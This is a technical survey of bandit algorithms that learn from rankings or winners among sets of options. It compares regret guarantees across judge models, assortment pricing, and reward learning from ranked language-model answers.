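For example, suppose α = 1 and B has won 40% of its results against A after 10,000 rounds. With 200 results, the margin is 0.21 and B's optimistic share is 61%, so B may still be a candidate. With 1,000 results, the margin is 0.096 and the share is 49.6%, so B drops out. If the two are not compared again, the margin slowly widens with ln t, and B qualifies for another test against A after about 22,000 rounds. These occasional tests are why regret keeps growing with ln T.

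The algorithm always shows either m + 1 options or one. Ranking the top m of m + 1 options already ranks all of them, and showing more options would not make the list any longer. With winner feedback, m is 1, so a learner allowed to show fifty options at once never shows more than two. The algorithm shows a single option only when it has strong evidence that this option is the best, because showing one option provides no information and a wrong choice incurs its full regret.

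The guarantee matches the lower bound when the rivals are equally strong, but it can be very loose otherwise. In a pool with one option of weight 1, one of weight 0.9 and ninety-eight of weight 0.1, the guarantee allows each weak option as many appearances as the strong rival needs, about 240 times as many as it takes to rule out a weak option. This is a weakness of the proof, but with long rankings the algorithm may also actually show weak options too often, because it has to find m challengers even when only one serious rival remains.

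Saha and Gopalan tested MaxMin-UCB on seven sets of weights, averaging over 50 runs. When up to ten options were shown at once and the judge reported five places, it had lower regret than two earlier algorithms on all seven sets of weights. Both earlier algorithms may show copies of the same option together, so they get less information from each ranking. In pools of 50 options with k fixed at 40, regret fell as the judge reported more places.

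### When the learner must show exactly k options

Saha and Gopalan also consider a drinks company that wants to find its k best products while it is already selling a range of k. Showing only the best drink is no longer allowed. The learner shows exactly k options in every round, receives a full ranking, and loses the difference between the average weight of the best k options and the average weight of the k on display. (The company's revenue could depend on the range in other ways, which leads to a different problem.)

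They prove that the regret is of order

((n − k)/(kΔ)) ln T

where Δ is the difference in weight between the last option that belongs in the best k and the first that does not. With 100 drinks, the factor (n − k)/k is 49 for ranges of two, 9 for ranges of ten and 1 for ranges of fifty.

The target changes along with k, so the very large apparent gain from larger sets is not a like-for-like comparison. A learner that looks for the best fifty of 100 drinks only has to exclude fifty, and Δ may be larger or smaller at that point in the ranking. The division by k also depends on averaging the loss over the drinks shown. The algorithm first fills the k places one by one, starting with the best option. It then keeps showing this range and tests any promising outsider by putting it in place of the weakest member. One bad drink in a range of ten therefore adds only a tenth of its shortfall to the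 averaged regret. If the company summed the loss instead, the k in the denominator would disappear.

### A judge who compares a random pair

Akash and colleagues use a different model of the judge, taken from *Battle of Bandits*. In effect, the judge picks two options at random from the set, compares them and reports the winner. With four options, A is in three of the six possible pairs. If A beats each rival 60% of the time, it wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the rounds, compared with 33% under Plackett–Luce.

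The two models differ more when one option is very strong. In one of them, an option that beats every rival every time would still win only half the rounds in a set of four and a fifth in a set of ten, because the judge often overlooks it. That seems unrealistic for a person who reads all the options, though it may suit a user who glances at two results on a page.

With this judge, larger sets cannot reduce averaged regret. Whenever a learner designed for sets of k asks for a set, we can draw two of the k options at random, show only those two and pass the winner back. The learner receives exactly the kind of reply it would have received for the whole set. Each option is equally likely to be drawn, so the expected averaged regret is also the same. If regret is summed over the options shown instead of averaged, pairs achieve the same learning with 2/k of the regret, so sets of ten incur five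 times as much regret as pairs.

### Filling a large set with two options

Akash and colleagues' algorithm, MetaDueling, is for learners that have to fill k places but have a good algorithm only for pairs. The pairwise algorithm picks two options, and MetaDueling fills the set with copies of them. If k is odd, a coin toss decides which option gets the extra copy.

Suppose k = 4 and X beats Y 60% of the time. The set contains two copies of each. Of the six possible pairs, four match X with Y, one matches X with its own copy, and one matches Y with its own copy. X is sure to win the round if the judge picks the two copies of X, so its chance of winning is

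1/6 + (4/6 × 0.6) = 0.567

X's lead over an even chance has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.067, which is two-thirds of its true size. For a set of any even size k, this factor is k/(2(k − 1)), which falls towards 1/2 as k grows. The better option still wins more than half the time, so the pairwise algorithm can use the replies without correction.

However, a smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. A lead two-thirds the size requires 2.25 times as many, and a lead half the size requires four times as many. The main term in MetaDueling's guarantee for fixed preferences grows by these factors, so the guarantee gets slightly worse as k increases. The problem is specific to this judge. A Plackett–Luce judge who saw two copies of X and two of Y would choose a copy of X 60% of the time, the same as in a pair.

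For fixed preferences, the regret is of order

(sum over the other options of 1/Δᵢ) × ln T

where Δᵢ is now the probability that the best option beats option i, minus one half. The earlier guarantee for this judge used the smallest gap for every option. If one rival has a gap of 0.01 and 98 others have a gap of 0.25, the sum is 492, while the older formula gives about 10,000.

The same algorithm also works when preferences change from round to round, even if an adversary chose the changes in advance to maximize regret. Its regret is of order √(nT), provided that one option still wins at least half of its comparisons with every other option in every round. Akash and colleagues use a pairwise algorithm called Versatile-DB that achieves both rates without knowing whether the preferences are fixed. Their lower bounds show that neither rate can improve with k.

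They suggest that showing only two distinct options in each set may waste the judge's ability to compare more, and ask whether a better method could learn faster. The argument about random pairs implies that such a method could recover at most the constant factor that MetaDueling loses by showing copies of the same option. A larger gain would require a judge who pays attention to more than two options.

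### When no option beats all the others

If preferences change a lot, there may be no option that wins at least half its comparisons in every round. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) therefore uses the Borda score, an option's probability of beating another option chosen at random. At least one option always has the highest total score over the T rounds.

The option with the highest Borda score is not always the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, but B's score is (0.49 + 0.90)/2 = 0.695. Borda regret is the gap between the highest Borda score and the average score of the options shown.

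Gajane uses the random-pair judge and also fills each set with copies of two options. For changing preferences, the regret of the algorithm, MiDEX, is at most

8.13 (n ln n)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

for every set size. The lower bound is of order n^(1/3) T^(2/3), so only a small logarithmic factor separates the two. A more detailed version of the upper bound depends slightly on k, with a constant that rises from about 6.7 for pairs to about 8 for very large sets.

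Borda regret is higher because the learner has to keep showing bad options. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves this for pairs by constructing pools in which the learner can separate the best option from the near-best ones only by comparing them with bad options. If their scores differ by ε, the learner can either ignore the difference, which adds about εT to its regret, or test the options against bad ones, which adds about n/ε². The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, at ε = (n/T)^(1/3), which gives the T^(2/3) rate.

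Here is how the rates compare for 100 options and 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and, for Borda regret, the small logarithmic factor:

| Preferences and target | Rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with one option that beats each other option 60% of the time | (n/Δ) ln T | about 18,000 |
| Changing, with one option that never falls below 50% | √(nT) | 100,000 |
| Changing, with the best total Borda score as the target | n^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 1,000,000 |

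None of these rates depends on k, the number of options in the set. The structure of the preferences and the definition of the best option affect regret far more than k does.

Akash and colleagues also give an algorithm for Borda regret, SA-MiDEX, that performs better when the preferences are fixed. It compares all the pairs in turn, then eliminates options with low Borda scores, while checking throughout whether the results for any pair have drifted from the early ones. If they have, it switches permanently to a version of Gajane's method. With fixed preferences, its regret grows no faster than (ln T)², compared with T^(2/3) in Gajane's guarantee. With changing preferences, the two guarantees match up to logarithmic factors once T exceeds n⁴, which is 100 million rounds for 100 options.

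The improvement for fixed preferences appears only after very many rounds. The guarantee includes a term of order n ln(nT)/Δ² for each weaker option, where Δ is its shortfall in Borda score. With 100 options and shortfalls of 0.1, these terms total more than 20 million. Ignoring constants, Gajane's guarantee is lower for the first several billion rounds. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee exceeds their lower bound by a factor of about n/Δ for each option, so a better algorithm may exist.

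### When the judge reports every pair

Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, prove a guarantee that tightens as more options are shown at once. Their learner receives the result of every pair of options shown, so this does not contradict the results for winner feedback. With ten options, the learner receives 45 results per round, which they model as independent.

Their algorithm, MultiRUCB, uses optimistic estimates to keep a list of candidates, much as MaxMin-UCB does. If all the candidates fit in one set, it shows them all. If there are too many, it draws a set from them at random, and includes the current favourite half the time. Regret is averaged over the set, and its leading term is proportional to

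((k + 1)/(k − 1)) ln T

The fraction is 3 for pairs, 1.67 for sets of four and 1.22 for sets of ten, and it never falls below 1. A set of ten gives 45 pairwise results per round, but the leading term in the guarantee is only about 2.5 times smaller than with pairs. No set size can make it more than three times smaller.

The fraction is the sum of 1 and 2/(k − 1). The 2/(k − 1) comes from rounds with too many candidates to fit in one set. Larger sets reduce the number of these rounds because each round gives more results against the best option. The 1 comes from rounds in which all the candidates fit, where the proof relies on only one useful result per round, even if the judge reports many. That is realistic when two strong candidates remain but pessimistic when there are ten, so MultiRUCB may gain more from larger sets than the guarantee implies.

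Du and colleagues suggest that a clinician's ranking of patients' recovery could supply all the pairwise results. Results from the same ranking are not independent, but the guarantee would probably still hold because the proof uses a separate count for each pair.

In their simulations with sets of up to 8 and up to 16 options, MultiRUCB had lower regret than three other algorithms designed for larger sets. One was a version of Sui and colleagues' SelfSparring, which fills each of the k places with a separate random draw that favours options with good records. As evidence accumulates, the places fill up with copies of the best option, and regret per round falls towards zero.

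Sui and colleagues prove that SelfSparring's total regret eventually grows on the order of n ln T/Δ, where Δ is the best option's lead over the second best. They treat k, the number of options compared at once, as a constant, so this rate does not show how regret depends on k. In their experiments, SelfSparring's advantage over pairwise methods generally grew as more options were compared at once, presumably because the extra pairwise results made up for the added regret of showing more options.

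### When the options' values change over time

Even a ranking of every option may not keep regret low if the options' values keep changing. To measure regret, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, compare the average actual value of the options shown with the value of the best single option over all T rounds. The judge ranks the options by their current values, following the Plackett–Luce model. They prove that if the judge's noise is low, no learner can avoid regret proportional to T. This holds with only two options, and even when the judge ranks all the options in every round.

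A ranking does not show how much better one option is than another. Suppose a judge who hardly ever errs puts A ahead of B in 60% of rounds, in no predictable order. In one case, A is better by 1 in those rounds and worse by 0.1 in the rest, so A is better by 0.56 on average. In the other, A is better by 0.1 in those rounds and worse by 1 in the rest, so B is better by 0.34 on average. The judge's rankings look the same in both cases, so a learner that does well in one must do badly in the other. Liu and colleagues' proof uses two sequences of values with the same property.

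Akash and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring regret in winning probabilities, which a learner can estimate directly from the comparisons. They also require one option to win at least half its comparisons in every round. The task is harder when regret depends on how much better an option is, and not just on how often it wins.

Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible again if the values change slowly enough. They break recent rankings into pairs and estimate the current values from how often each option wins. This method relies on the judge making mistakes, because error-free rankings would show only the order of the options. A Plackett–Luce judge ranks two options in the wrong order more often when their values are close, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the values are.

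Let P be the total change in the values over all T rounds. If the judge ranks every option in each round, the regret from estimating the values is of order P^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. If the judge ranks only the options in a smaller set, the regret is of order P^(1/5) T^(4/5). With a million rounds and a total change of 1,000, the regret is about 100,000 in the first case and 250,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, regret grows more slowly than T as long as P does. Larger sets help to the extent that they make each option appear more often, because part of the estimation error is inversely proportional to an option's chance of appearing in a round.

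The judge may also be a long-term customer who ranks the options by their average value so far. This average changes less and less, so it is easier to estimate. If the customer ranks every option in each round with a fixed amount of noise, regret can be sublinear even when the current values change rapidly. If the customer ranks only a smaller set, the proof again needs a limit on P, which must grow more slowly than T^(1/3). This limit is probably stricter than necessary, because in simulations with ten options and sets of three, five and ten, regret was still sublinear when P grew as fast as T^0.7.

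## What changes when the set shown earns the reward?

A shop that can display up to k of its n products earns money from whatever the customer buys, so it has a reason to display all k. A learner looking for one best option, by contrast, avoids further regret by showing only that option.

Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017), in *MNL-Bandit*, call this problem the multinomial logit bandit. (Multinomial logit is another name for the Plackett–Luce rule for choosing a winner.) Each customer is one round. The shop knows the price of every product but not its weight, wᵢ. The customer may also buy nothing, and this choice has a weight of its own, w₀, which most researchers set to 1. The chance of a sale is then:

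P(customer buys i) = wᵢ / (w₀ + sum of the weights of the products shown)

A set's expected revenue is the price of each product times its chance of being bought, summed over the set. Regret is the shortfall from the expected revenue of the best possible set, summed over all T customers.

If all prices are equal, revenue depends only on whether the customer buys something. The best set then consists of the k products with the largest weights, and increasing k raises revenue. With unequal prices, adding a product can lower revenue. Suppose product A costs $10 and has a weight of 0.5. Shown alone, it sells to a third of customers and earns $3.33 per customer. Adding a product with a weight of 1 and a price of $4 raises this to $3.60, but if the price is $2, revenue falls to $2.80, because some people who would have bought A now buy the cheaper product. In general, a new product raises revenue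 only if its price is higher than what the set already earns per customer. As *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out, high-priced products therefore strongly influence which set is best.

### Does a longer shelf reduce regret?

Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm shows the same set to successive customers until one buys nothing. It then counts the sales of each product. Because of independence of irrelevant alternatives, this count equals the product's weight on average (with w₀ = 1), whatever else was in the set. The algorithm averages the counts, adds a margin for uncertainty to get an optimistic estimate of each weight, and next shows the set that would earn the most if those estimates were correct.

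Larger sets make the counting faster, especially when customers rarely buy. Suppose ten products each have a weight of 0.5. If the shop shows all ten together, it takes six customers on average to get one count for each product. If it shows them as five pairs, it takes ten. With weights of 0.05, most customers buy nothing, and it takes 1.5 customers on average with all ten together and 5.5 with pairs.

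If no product is more popular than buying nothing, the main term in the algorithm's regret bound is of order √(nT), up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the set size k. With 1,000 products (n), a million customers (T) and a top price of 1, √(nT) is about 32,000. Agrawal and colleagues proved a lower bound of only √(nT/k), which is 10,000 for sets of ten, so it remained possible that a better algorithm could reduce regret by showing larger sets.

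The proof sorts the products into n/k bundles of k identical products and makes one bundle slightly more attractive than the rest. The shop has to find that bundle, which is at least as hard as finding the best of n/k slot machines. But bundling makes the shop's task too easy, because every sale from a bundle is evidence about all k products in it, so the shop only has to learn about n/k bundles.

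Chen and Wang (2017), in *A Note on a Tight Lower Bound for Capacitated MNL-Bandit Assortment Selection*, remove this shortcut by letting any k products be the good ones. All prices are 1, ordinary products have a weight of 1/k, and good ones have a weight of (1 + ε)/k. The proof then compares two neighbouring pools that differ in a single product, which is good in one and ordinary in the other:

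1. Showing that product to one customer adds at most 63ε²/k to the evidence about which pool is the real one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. The shop fills at most k places per customer, so the average product appears at most Tk/n times. The k cancels, and the evidence about it is of order ε²T/n.
3. If ε is a small multiple of √(n/T), this is too little evidence to identify the good products reliably. The shop keeps showing many wrong ones and loses an amount proportional to ε per customer.
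4. Over T customers, the loss is of order εT, which is √(nT).

The lower bound now matches Agrawal and colleagues' guarantee up to logarithmic factors, so the apparent gain from larger sets disappears. The proof requires k to be at most n/4. Some limit on k is necessary, because a shop with equal prices and room for everything can display its whole stock and have no regret. Chen and Wang conjecture that the result still holds when k is a fixed share of n below one half, but they do not know what happens above that.

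### The weight of buying nothing

The weights in this construction shrink as 1/k, so a shelf of fifty products attracts no more buyers than a shelf of two. That is a strange assumption for a shop considering a longer shelf, since adding products would normally increase the chance of a sale.

Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, worked out how much this matters. They describe each product by d features, such as size or colour, and assume that its log-weight is a weighted sum of them. The shop has d numbers to learn instead of n weights, and the features may change from one customer to the next. With equal prices, they show that the worst-case regret is of order

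(√(w₀k)/(w₀ + k)) × d√T

up to logarithms, once T is large enough. Product weights here stay within a fixed range as k grows. Chen and Wang's pool corresponds to w₀ = k, because dividing every product's weight by k has the same effect as multiplying the weight of buying nothing by k. The first factor in the formula depends on the set size as follows:

| Set size | w₀ = 1 | w₀ = 10 | w₀ = k |
|---|---|---|---|
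| 2 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If w₀ stays at 1, regret falls roughly as √(T/k), and going from two products to fifty cuts it by a factor of about 3.4. If w₀ grows with k, this gain disappears, as Chen and Wang found. The middle column shows that if most customers buy nothing when few products are shown, regret rises with k at first and falls only once k exceeds w₀.

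Lee and Oh attribute the gain in the first column to extra feedback. With equal prices the shop always fills all k places, so it gets feedback about more products from each customer. But a mistake also loses fewer sales as the set grows. Suppose the shop shows products whose weights are all 1 when it could have shown others with weights 10% higher. With w₀ = 1, the better products would raise the chance of a sale by 2.1 percentage points for sets of two, 0.8 for sets of ten and 0.2 for sets of fifty, because nearly everyone already buys something from a large set. The loss from a given error therefore falls faster than the regret bound does, so the lower regret doesn't prove that the shop learns the weights any faster. With w₀ = k, the same mistake lowers the chance of a sale by 2.4 points whatever the size of the set.

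The guarantee also contains a second term that does not grow with T but can grow as k², so larger sets need more customers before the first term becomes the larger one. With five features and w₀ = 1, and ignoring constants, this takes several million customers for sets of ten and several billion for sets of fifty.

### Why unequal prices remove the gain

When prices differ and w₀ = 1, Lee and Oh prove that the worst-case regret is of order d√T and does not improve as k grows, because the best set may have fewer than k products. Suppose one product has a weight of 1 and a price of 1, so it earns 0.5 per customer when shown alone. If every other product is priced below 0.5, the best set is that product by itself, even if the shop has room to show fifty. Half the customers still buy nothing, so errors in the estimated weights lose as much revenue as they would if the shop could show only one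 product. The shop could learn more by showing cheap products, but it would lose revenue.

This result concerns the worst case. Lee and Oh stress that unequal prices do not make every problem harder, and a shop whose prices differ only slightly would probably still benefit from showing more products at once.

Lee and Oh's simulations show the same contrast. They used 100 products with five features and a no-purchase weight of 1, and averaged results over 20 runs of 3,000 customers. Regret tended to fall as the set size rose from 5 to 10 to 15 when prices were equal, both for their own algorithm and for two older ones, but there was no such trend when prices were random. The older algorithms' guarantees did not improve with set size, so those guarantees were evidently too pessimistic for equal prices.

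*Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) refines these results. Its confidence bounds are tighter and no longer widen with k, and its regret bound depends on the variance of the outcomes.

Some papers with similar titles study a different problem. *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) studies a learner that takes one action and sees which of several outcomes follows. For example, a website recommends a product, and the user buys it, saves it for later or leaves. The regret bound contains the square root of the number of possible outcomes, but this number is not the size of a comparison set.

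### When the learner earns the sum of the rewards

A recommendation service may benefit from every item on the page, not only the one a user picks. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini (2026), in *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback*, study a learner that must show exactly k of n options and earns the sum of their rewards. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and can change every round, and an adversary may have chosen them all in advance to make learning difficult. Regret is the shortfall in total reward over T rounds compared with the best fixed set of k options.

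In each round the user also picks a winner, choosing each item shown with probability proportional to its current reward. This is the Plackett–Luce model with the rewards as weights, and the user must pick an item. The service might see both the page's total value, such as the time spent on it, and the item picked.

The growth of regret with k depends on what the learner sees. Dividing by k gives the regret per option shown. The last two columns give this figure for 100 options and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

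| What the learner sees | Total regret | Regret per option | k = 2 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | k^1.5 √(nT) | √(knT) | 14,000 | 71,000 |
| Sum and winner | k√(nT) | √(nT) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every option's reward | √(knT) | √(nT/k) | 7,100 | 1,400 |

Regret per option grows with set size if the learner sees only the sum of the rewards, stays the same if the learner also sees which option won, and shrinks if the learner sees every reward. Earlier researchers established the first and third rates. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini prove the second, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, though their constants differ by a factor of thousands.

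The sum alone does not show how much each option contributed, and this gets harder to work out as the set grows. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini's algorithm solves the problem by crediting the whole sum to the winner. Suppose the three options shown have rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The first option wins with probability 0.8/1.5, so its average credit is 1.5 × 0.8/1.5 = 0.8, which equals its reward. The same holds for the other two. The algorithm also divides each credit by the probability of showing that option, so that rarely shown options are not underrated.

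These estimates are right on average but noisy, since one option gets all the credit in each round. The bound on their variance is k times as high as when the learner sees every reward. Regret grows with the square root of the variance, so it is √k times as high in the second row of the table as in the third.

In simulations with ten options and sets of four, regret was lowest for the learner that observed every reward and highest for the one that observed only their sum. With 20 options, the gaps between the methods widened as the sets grew.

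### Why seeing only the winner is not enough

If the learner sees only the winner, its regret can grow in proportion to T, so it may never learn to choose well. This remains true even if it also sees the winner's reward. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini prove this by constructing two situations that produce identical feedback but have different best sets. In one version of their construction there are six options, A, B and four others, and the learner shows three at a time. Every reward is 0 or 1, and each round is of one of three kinds:

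| Share of rounds | Reward of A | Reward of B | Rewards of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 0 | 1 | 1 for one of them, chosen at random |
| 2/9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for all |
| 3/9 | 1 | 0 | 1 for all |

A is better than B because it earns a reward in 5/9 of the rounds and B in only 4/9. But in many of A's good rounds every other option is good too, so A often loses to one of them. Suppose the learner shows A with two of the four others. A wins all the rounds of the second kind and a third of those of the third kind, so it wins with a reward of 1 in 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 of all rounds.

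If the learner shows B in A's place, B can earn a reward only in rounds of the first kind. In half of these, neither of the other two options has a reward, so B always wins. In the other half, one of them does, and B wins half the time. B therefore wins 3/4 of these rounds, or 1/3 of all rounds, the same share as A. Rounds in which every option shown has a reward of 0 are also equally common whether the learner shows A or B.

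If A and B swapped roles, so that B was the better option, the learner would see each possible reply exactly as often as before, whichever sets it showed. More rounds would therefore not help it tell which option is better. To force a choice between A and B, the full proof adds many rounds in which two of the other options are the only ones with a reward. Those two then belong in the best set, which leaves one place for A or B. In at least one of the two situations, the learner loses an average of at least about 0.014 per round.

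The learner could detect the difference from the sum of the rewards, because sets that include A have a higher total on average. The reward of one displayed option, picked at random, would also be enough. Cesa-Bianchi and Papini show that with this feedback, regret is again of order k√(nT), up to logarithmic factors. Unlike a winner's record, a random pick does not depend on how well the other options are doing.

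The guaranteed loss can be small when the pool is much larger than the set. For sets of three from 100 options, it is about 0.0006 per round. The result also depends on rewards that change together. Saha and Gopalan proved that when the weights are fixed and the learner may settle on a single option, observing only the winners is enough for regret to grow only as ln T.

### When only the winner's reward counts

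Cesa-Bianchi and Papini also consider a learner that earns only the winner's reward, which is closer to the shop's problem. If the learner sees the winner and the sum of the rewards, regret can again grow in proportion to T. If it instead sees the winner and the winner's reward, regret grows only as √T, but it can rise exponentially with k.

Such a learner may have to test every possible set separately. In the lower-bound proof, each option has a reward of 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest. One special set of k options is slightly more likely than the others to contain at least one reward of 1 in a given round, so it earns slightly more. Any smaller group of its members has the same pattern of rewards as other groups of that size, so the learner can find the special set only by showing it. With 100 options, there are 4,950 possible sets of two and about 75 million sets of five. Once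 T exceeds about 800 million rounds, the lower bound on regret for sets of five is about 44 times as high as for pairs.

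## Do the gains hold when rewards are learned from features?

The gains hold if the judge ranks the answers. With a full ranking of k answers in every round, the best guarantee for the final policy's suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given gap falls roughly as 1/k. But this guarantee applies only after millions of rounds, and the evidence for shorter runs comes mostly from simulated judges.

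Many of the earlier theorems give every option its own weight, so the learner finds out about an option only by showing it. That does not suit a language model, which writes new answers to new prompts. As in the shop problem, theorists instead describe each combination of prompt and answer by d features, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + ... (d terms)

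The learner knows the features but not the coefficients θ. Zhu and colleagues note that the features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed. They keep these features fixed, although developers often continue to train them. The judge follows the Plackett–Luce model, in which an option's reward is the log of its weight.

Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. Answer A has features (0.9, 0.1) and a reward of 0.74, while answer B has features (0.2, 0.8) and a reward of 0.32, so A beats B 60% of the time. Each result is evidence about the coefficients, so it helps the learner judge answers that nobody has compared. But A is more accurate than B by 0.7 and less brief by 0.7, so comparing them reveals only the difference between the two coefficients. To learn both, the learner needs a third answer. A ranking of k answers gives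 information about up to k − 1 combinations of the coefficients, compared with one for a pair.

The earlier pair-equivalents also hold in this model. If the answers in a set have equal rewards, a full ranking of ten answers is still worth 14.1 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from the set, whatever the features are.

This advantage shrinks when the learner chooses its pairs well. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each pick by the judge adds at most 1 unit of information, summed over all the coefficients. A pair of equally good answers with opposite feature vectors of length 1 reaches this limit. A ranking of five equally good answers is worth at most 3.4 such comparisons, and a ranking of ten at most 7.9. If the judge names only the winner, that is a single pick, so a larger set can't provide more total information than the best pair.

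These figures suggest that the squared error should fall roughly as 1/k when the judge ranks every set. However, the error bounds in the first guarantees for this model grew with k.

### Why the early guarantees grew worse with k

Zhu and colleagues prove that when rewards are estimated from whole rankings, the error in a typical reward difference is at most of order k²√(d/T). This bound is 25 times larger for sets of ten than for pairs, so the learner would need 625 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

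The real error cannot behave like this, because a learner could pick two of the ten answers at random before looking at the ranking and keep only their order. Under Plackett–Luce, that order is an ordinary pairwise comparison. A ranking of ten is therefore at least as useful as a comparison of a random pair from the same set. Zhu and colleagues also say that the factor is probably loose.

The looseness is clearest in how the proof measures information. It averages over the pairs in a ranking instead of adding them up, so a ranking of ten options counts as no more information than a single pair. The allowance for random error probably still grows with the number of pairs, which would explain the k².

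Zhu and colleagues prove that breaking rankings into pairs is less efficient than using whole rankings once there are enough data. Their bound for pairs makes them look better than whole rankings, because it is of order √(d/T) and does not depend on k. When the answers have equal rewards, breaking sets of ten into pairs loses about 13% of the information, as before, whatever the features are.

Two later papers carry over the k² factor. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) bounds the squared error by k⁶d²/T, or k³d/√T after taking the square root. Four of the six powers of k come from Zhu and colleagues' bound. The other two arise because the paper sums the squared errors of all k(k − 1)/2 pairs in a set, so the average error per pair still grows only as k².

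*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to a pool of n answers. It covers all the pairs in the pool with about 4n²/k² sets and applies the k⁶ bound to each, which gives a total squared error of order n²k⁴d²/T. Averaged over the roughly n²/2 pairs, the squared error is of order k⁴d²/T, so the bound on the error again grows as k². The three guarantees therefore share one loose step and are not independent evidence that larger sets do harm.

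Mukherjee and colleagues also analyse a judge who gives every answer a noisy score instead of ranking the set. The total squared error over the k answers to a prompt is then of order d²/T, which does not depend on k, so the average error per answer falls as the set grows. They choose prompts in essentially the same way for scores and rankings, which again suggests that the growth with k comes from the analysis of rankings.

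Poor coverage, by contrast, does cause a loss. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers, some of which rarely appear in the comparisons. A policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward then has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are, because a rarely shown answer can receive a high estimate by chance. To address this, they subtract a penalty from the estimated reward of answers whose features the data cover poorly. Their example uses pairs, but they note that the problem remains with larger sets.

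### Choosing which sets to rank

If the learner can choose what the judge sees, it can avoid poor coverage from the start. Mukherjee and colleagues take a set of prompts, each with k answers, and choose which prompts to send to the judge using optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments before any results arrive.

The learner's uncertainty about the d coefficients forms an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions the comparisons have tested least. Mukherjee and colleagues choose how often to send each prompt to minimize the ellipsoid's volume, and they prove that this also minimizes the uncertainty for the worst-covered prompt. Their allocation never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different prompts, which is 15 for five features, even if the collection is unlimited.

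The experiment used 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset with several AI-written answers to each question. A simulated Plackett–Luce judge ranked five answers at a time. After 150 rounds, the method ordered the answers as well as the best competing method did after 500. But that competing method compared only two answers per round, so the larger sets may explain part of the difference. The method also did better than picking questions at random and having all five answers ranked, so the choice of questions matters too.

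Thekumparampil and colleagues also let the learner choose which k of the n answers to put together. This is a much larger search, since 100 answers form about 17 trillion sets of ten. Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, builds up a plan one set at a time:

1. Give each pair of answers a score for how uncertain the difference in their rewards would still be under the current plan.
2. Draw a random sample of sets, of up to 100,000 in their largest experiments.
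3. Add up the pair scores within each sampled set, and find the set with the highest total.
4. Shift some of the plan's rounds to that set, and repeat.

In their experiments, larger sets helped, although their guarantee gets worse as the set size k grows. With a simulated judge and the same number of rounds, sets of three left a smaller share of pairs in the wrong order than sets of two did, on all three datasets. The share also fell as k rose when they replaced the simulated judge with the relevance rankings supplied with two of the datasets. Because those rankings are fixed, a repeated question always gets the same reply, so this second test shows little about noisy judges.

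### How M-AUPO builds a set

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee that improves with k for their algorithm, M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization). In each round, a new prompt arrives at random, the learner shows up to k of the n possible answers, and the judge ranks all the answers shown.

M-AUPO gives every possible set a score. In the version that breaks rankings into pairs, each pair contributes p(1 − p) times the squared uncertainty about its difference in reward, where p is the predicted chance that one answer beats the other. The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information in a comparison, so a pair with an obvious winner counts for little. The set's score is the sum over its pairs divided by the number of answers. The algorithm then works as follows:

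1. Start with the pair of answers that has the highest score.
2. Add the answer that raises the score most. Repeat until the set has k answers or every remaining answer would lower the score.
3. Show the set to the judge, and update the estimated coefficients from the ranking.
4. After T rounds, return the policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

Suppose the first pair contributes 0.8, so its score is 0.8/2 = 0.4. A third answer would contribute 0.3 with one of the two and 0.2 with the other. This would raise the total to 1.3 and the score to 1.3/3, or about 0.43, so M-AUPO adds the answer. In general, M-AUPO adds an answer if its contributions with the answers already chosen add up to at least the current score.

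The update in step 3 changes the coefficients slightly, and changes them less in directions that earlier rounds have already tested. The computation per update does not grow with the number of past rounds, as it would if M-AUPO refitted the model to all the data. M-AUPO makes one update for each pick if it uses whole rankings, or one for each pair if it splits the rankings into pairs.

The score for whole rankings is harder to compute because it averages over all the rankings the judge might give. Lee and colleagues approximate this average with five random rankings. Finding the set with the highest score is also intractable in general, but the proof does not require it.

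### Why the gap shrinks

The proof links the policy's mistakes to the uncertainty that M-AUPO removes:

1. The policy loses reward on a prompt only if it overrates its own choice relative to the best answer. The loss is at most the uncertainty about the difference between these two answers, times a factor of order √d.
2. M-AUPO starts from the highest-scoring pair and never lowers the score. Its set therefore scores at least as high as the pair made up of the best answer and the policy's choice, even though the learner does not know which answers those are.
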